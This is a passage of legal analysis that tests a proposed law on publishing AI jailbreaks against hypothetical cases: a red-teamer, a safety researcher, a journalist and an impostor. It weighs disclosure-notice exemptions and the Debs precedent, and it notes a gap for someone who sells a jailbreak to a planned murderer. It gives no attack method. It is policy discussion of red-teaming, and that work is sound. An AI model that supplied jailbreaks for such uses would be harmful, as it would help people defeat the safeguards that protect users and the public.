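The red-teamer is safe at an early stage, because an officer can check the date of her email and read her paper. The safety researcher's scores probably fall outside subsection (1). The journalist is unlikely to give 90 days' notice, so she depends on her lack of criminal purpose and on the rule about proof. The impostor has no exemption, but he told nobody what he hoped for, so he would probably be acquitted unless investigators found evidence beyond the post.

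A more patient impostor could secure the exemption by sending an email and waiting. This is tolerable for a hosted chatbot, since the developer has had three months to repair the fault, but with an open-weight model he loses very little by waiting. The requirement to omit the instructions the system gave also hinders honest researchers, because other scientists may need those answers to check the work. The clause doesn't limit searches either, so the police could still take the journalist's laptop to look for evidence against her source.

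Subsection (3) would let a judge dismiss a case that rested only on a researcher's politics and the contents of her paper. It would not have protected Debs if the court had treated his praise for men who obstructed the draft as evidence of his aims rather than as opinion, and prosecutors would certainly argue for that reading. Once there is other evidence, however thin, jurors can also hear the opinions.

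The clause also exempts a person who sells a jailbreak purely for money to someone he knows is planning a murder. A legislature could fill that gap with a separate offence based on knowledge, provided it applied only to information given to a specified recipient and not to publication.
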